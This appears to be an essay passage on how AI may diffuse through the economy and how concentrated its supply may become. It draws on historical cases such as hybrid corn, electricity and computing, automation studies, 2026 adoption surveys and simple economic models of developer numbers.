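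Farmers who plant hybrids buy new seed every year because seed saved from the harvest loses much of the hybrid's advantage. Most American wheat farmers instead plant seed saved from their own harvest, so private companies have little reason to develop wheat varieties. Open-weight AI models resemble saved seed, since anyone who has a copy can keep using it without paying the developer. This protects users from a dominant supplier but makes it harder for developers to fund the next model.

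### How long countries wait

Corn and motors are only two cases, and both are American. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, though the lag varied enormously between technologies.

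| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag before countries adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The lag measures when a technology arrives in a country, not how much people then use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a typical technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the S-shaped curve disappears once researchers count how heavily each adopter uses a technology.

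The short lags at the bottom of the table probably exaggerate how much diffusion has sped up. Nobody can yet observe a forty-year lag for something invented in 2009, and the researchers chose technologies that had already spread widely. The mobile network data also count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Even so, the difference between the internet and solar power is too large for measurement problems to explain. The internet could use telephone lines and computers that people already had, while solar power needed new equipment in every place. Anyone with a phone and a connection can use a chatbot, so in this respect AI is much closer to the internet.

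### Computing splits into layers

In 1980 the leading computer companies, such as IBM and DEC, were vertically integrated, meaning each handled most stages of the business itself, from components to sales. Baldwin (2017) describes in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* how such companies had almost disappeared by 2000. By then, separate firms supplied chips, computers, operating systems and applications.

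Baldwin explains the change by comparing two kinds of technology. A steel mill or sewing-machine factory is a chain of steps, and its output is limited by the slowest of them:

*Q* = min(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₙ),

where each *q* is the capacity of one step. Dividing the work more finely can make things worse unless somebody watches the whole chain and keeps fixing the slowest step, which favours a single company with managers in charge of everything. A computer built from standard parts rewards variety instead. Suppose it needs three parts, and any company's version of a part has an even chance of being good. With five integrated companies to choose from, a buyer finds a computer with three good parts 49% of the time. If the buyer can mix parts from all five, the figure is 91%.

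The division of the computer industry is the best historical precedent for Hanson's market of specialised suppliers, though it depended on parts that fit together reliably. It also shows how one firm can dominate a layer of a divided industry. IBM bought the processor for its personal computer from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Many companies soon made compatible computers, but nearly all of them needed the same two suppliers, and in 1999 an American court found that Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for these computers.

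These positions weakened when a new kind of computing arrived. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) studied thirty years of the industry and argued that the important competition was between platforms, the shared standards on which many firms build. A new platform usually began by serving customers the old one had neglected, then moved into the old one's markets. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, trace how IBM and then Microsoft each dominated one era but had trouble dominating the next. A company's existing business can hinder a new one that needs different methods.

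Computer users gained a great deal despite these monopolies. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that computers' share of American business income has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since the 1980s, even though computers are now everywhere. Prices fell so fast that people could buy vastly more computing without spending a much larger share of their income on it.

### Automation before the latest AI

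From about 2013, many commentators said that an automation revolution had begun and would soon destroy huge numbers of jobs. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for signs of this revolution in American data from 1999 to 2019. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were, and reports on many other features of the same jobs.

They reasoned that a new kind of automation should change how much automation there is, which jobs are automated, or what happens to the people who do them. They first tried to predict which jobs were most automated from pay, the number of people employed, and two published measures of a job's vulnerability to automation. These accounted for about 15% of the differences in automation between jobs. A set of 25 ordinary job features accounted for more than half, and the best single predictor was whether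 the speed of equipment determined the pace of work. The features that predicted automation in 1999 still predicted it in 2019, which suggests that automation was still mostly the old mechanical kind.

Average automation did not rise significantly either, but Hanson concedes in Overcoming Bias' *Automation* that this result could be misleading, because experts may have judged jobs by the standards of their time. If an office considered highly automated in 1999 would have seemed ordinary in 2019, the scores could have stayed level while automation increased greatly. Jobs did gradually acquire features that make automation easier, enough to raise the expected level of automation by about a third of a standard deviation. Hanson thinks this may be because neighbouring tasks were automated.

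Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose pay or workers. Scholl and Hanson tested six possible effects on pay and employment, and the only significant one was a rise in employment. An article from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations that other writers had named as being in danger. It also found little evidence that job losses were speeding up in general, either in employment since 1999 or in the bureau's projections to 2029.

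In May 2025, Hanson added a note to the Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, reporting that five more years of data had made little difference. The study is good evidence that the alarm about automation in the 2010s was premature. We can't conclude much from it about 2026, because the data predate AI agents that could do tasks lasting more than a few minutes or hours. It also has no bearing on how many firms supply automation.

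### AI at work in 2026

Many people have now tried AI at work, but far fewer rely on it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures that a quarter of American businesses use AI, including over 60% of computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) reports that 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. In *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026), 37% of companies said AI had some effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than in the previous survey.

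The three surveys used different questions and different groups of respondents, so their percentages can't be combined. A company counts as a user even if only one department has AI, and Gallup's 53% includes people who open a chatbot once every three months. Comin and colleagues found the same gap between occasional and daily use in older technologies, where having a technology often didn't mean using it heavily.

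McKinsey's flat figure fits the history of electric motors. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves their work unchanged has done roughly what factory owners did when they attached a motor to the old shafts. However, profits are a poor measure of the total benefit. If AI lowers costs for every firm in an industry, competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

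### The case for gradual effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to adopt the products. Each has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A language model may improve in months, but a hospital has to test a product built on it, train staff, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They expected the effects on the economy and society to take decades, as with electricity, which they also call a "normal" technology despite its huge effects.

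Since then, AI has advanced faster than most people expected, and Kapoor and Narayanan have adjusted their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in what AI can do.

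Charles Jones gives an economic reason for delay. Most products need many tasks to go well, and one failure can ruin the product, as when a faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". As AI makes some tasks almost free, the others limit what the economy can produce.

To estimate the size of this effect with a simple model, suppose AI takes over a fraction *s* of all work, measured by cost, and does it for free, and the workers move to the remaining work. If every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If people can partly substitute cheap tasks for expensive ones, output rises by more. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that a 10% increase in a task's relative price reduces its relative use by about 5%, the factor is 1/(1 − *s*)².

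| Share of work AI makes free | Output, fixed proportions | Output, some substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gain comes at the end. Jones and Christopher Tonetti find the same pattern in a fuller model, fitted to historical data, in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. Growth can eventually explode, but the weak links make it build slowly. Jones adds that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet never moved American growth per person far from 2% a year, and that AI may only keep growth from slowing.

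Jones gives radiology as one example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones expects wages to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, which may include driving.

### Developers as their own first customers

All of this concerns the wider economy, but an AI developer doesn't have to wait for hospitals to change their procedures before it uses a new model to write code, run experiments and train a successor. Its staff already work with software, so it has little to reorganise. *s* could reach 99% at the developer while it was still 30% in a hospital, and by the table's arithmetic the developer would then be far more productive than its customers. Surveys of ordinary businesses would not detect this difference.

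Software also spreads without new factories. A manufacturer in 1910 had to rebuild its factory to use electricity well, but an AI developer can give every existing customer a better model overnight.

The reply is strong against anyone who infers from slow adoption that AI research must be slow, but weaker as an argument that one developer can do without the rest of the economy. Every copy of a model runs on chips in a data centre, which is in effect a factory that someone has to pay for. According to Fortune's article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate.

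A company in that position needs either very fast growth in sales or very patient investors. If it stopped selling its best model and used it only privately, it would lose income it needs for its next computers. Slow adoption therefore restrains a leading developer somewhat by limiting its budget. The restraint would disappear if the private model could soon earn enough money in other ways, such as trading shares or designing drugs.

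### Who supplies AI

The supply of AI is much more concentrated than its use. In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) argues that this is because developers improve models largely by using more computing power and data, which requires enormous investment. Those who invest early learn from doing so, collect data from users, and can afford the next round. Moggi therefore expects concentration to last. Heِ also warns against treating an AI company's high revenue per employee as a sign of high productivity, since it may come from the power to charge high prices.

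The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra are more cautious in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They describe fierce competition among the leading developers but also find economies of scale and scope that could reduce the number of competitors. They worry that the market might tip towards one firm, and that companies that control chips or cloud computing might extend their power to models.

A standard economic model shows what the number of developers depends on. Suppose customers spend a total of *S* a year on AI, each developer has to spend *F* a year on research and training, and identical developers compete by choosing how much to sell. With *n* developers, each earns *S*/*n*² before paying *F*, so the market has room for about

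*n* = √(*S*/*F*).

If *S* is $200 billion and *F* is $10 billion, only four developers can cover their costs. If *F* rises to $40 billion while the market stays the same size, only two can. If the market also grows fourfold, four can again. Scale therefore leads to a single supplier only if the cost of staying at the frontier grows much faster than the market, or if one developer offers something the others can't match.

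Spending on AI has grown extremely fast. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, which shows that a developer's market share can change quickly. The lead in capability also changed hands several times in the autumn of 2026. Google is a third large supplier, but its share is hard to calculate because it sells AI together with many other products.

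These companies also don't earn the profits expected of a secure monopoly. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. Developers in a race may accept losses now in the hope of dominating later, so this doesn't prove that competition will last. But it suggests that much of the money developers receive goes to whoever supplies their computers. This follows from Jones's argument, because the scarcest link in a chain earns the highest returns.

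Hardware is the scarcest part of the AI supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers buy to train and run models, and a lot of software depends on its programming tools, much as applications once depended on Microsoft's operating system. Google and Amazon also design chips that developers can use instead. But nearly all of these designers rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for their most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for the most advanced chip-printing machines.

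| Layer | Main suppliers | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced chip-printing machines | ASML | One supplier |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | Close to one supplier |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | One leader with serious rivals |
| Best closed models | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | A few suppliers, and the leader changes |
| Open-weight models | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Amazon, Mistral and others | Many suppliers |
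| Applications | Thousands of firms | Little concentration overall |

The layers furthest from the user are the lumpiest. This somewhat favours Hanson's argument, because a company that dominates chips usually wants several customers. Intel sold processors to dozens of computer makers, and if only one had survived, that company could have demanded much lower prices. Hanson listed firms' need to buy inputs from each other among the things that narrow gaps between competitors. But a supplier of scarce chips could favour one developer, or a government could force it to, and the other developers would have no alternative supplier.

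Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own programming test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. If both costs are per attempt and a customer can recognise and discard failures, each success from Ergo costs about 13% as much as one from Opus. Customers with easy, checkable work therefore have good reason to switch, so the leading developers depend on harder tasks for their highest prices.

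### Where AI fits the historical pattern

These histories mostly support Hanson on users. Electricity, hybrid corn and computers all spread far beyond the firms that developed them, and most of the people who gained had no part in inventing them. The record on suppliers is more mixed. Corn seed and computing had several competing firms for most of their history, but the seed industry became more concentrated after everyone had adopted hybrid corn, and single firms took over particular layers of computing.

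A single supplier tends to last where a competitor would have to duplicate an expensive network, such as electric wires or telephone lines. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Software that other companies' products depend on can have a similar effect, although Microsoft's position was less secure than a power company's. Language models have neither feature in a strong form. A developer can serve the whole world without laying wires to each customer, and customers can send the same written request to a rival's model. This could change if assistants accumulate years of private information about their users that is hard to transfer to a rival. For now, the market for models looks like one with a few large suppliers, while advanced chip-making looks much closer to having a single supplier.

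History is a weaker guide to a technology that can improve itself. The closest precedent is the computer, because engineers have long used computers to design better chips. That feedback helped computing power grow exponentially for decades. No company gained permanent control, partly because specialised firms sold the design software to competing chip designers. But engineers still did most of the thinking. If AI systems take over that work too, a developer could keep the equivalent of both the software and the engineers to itself.
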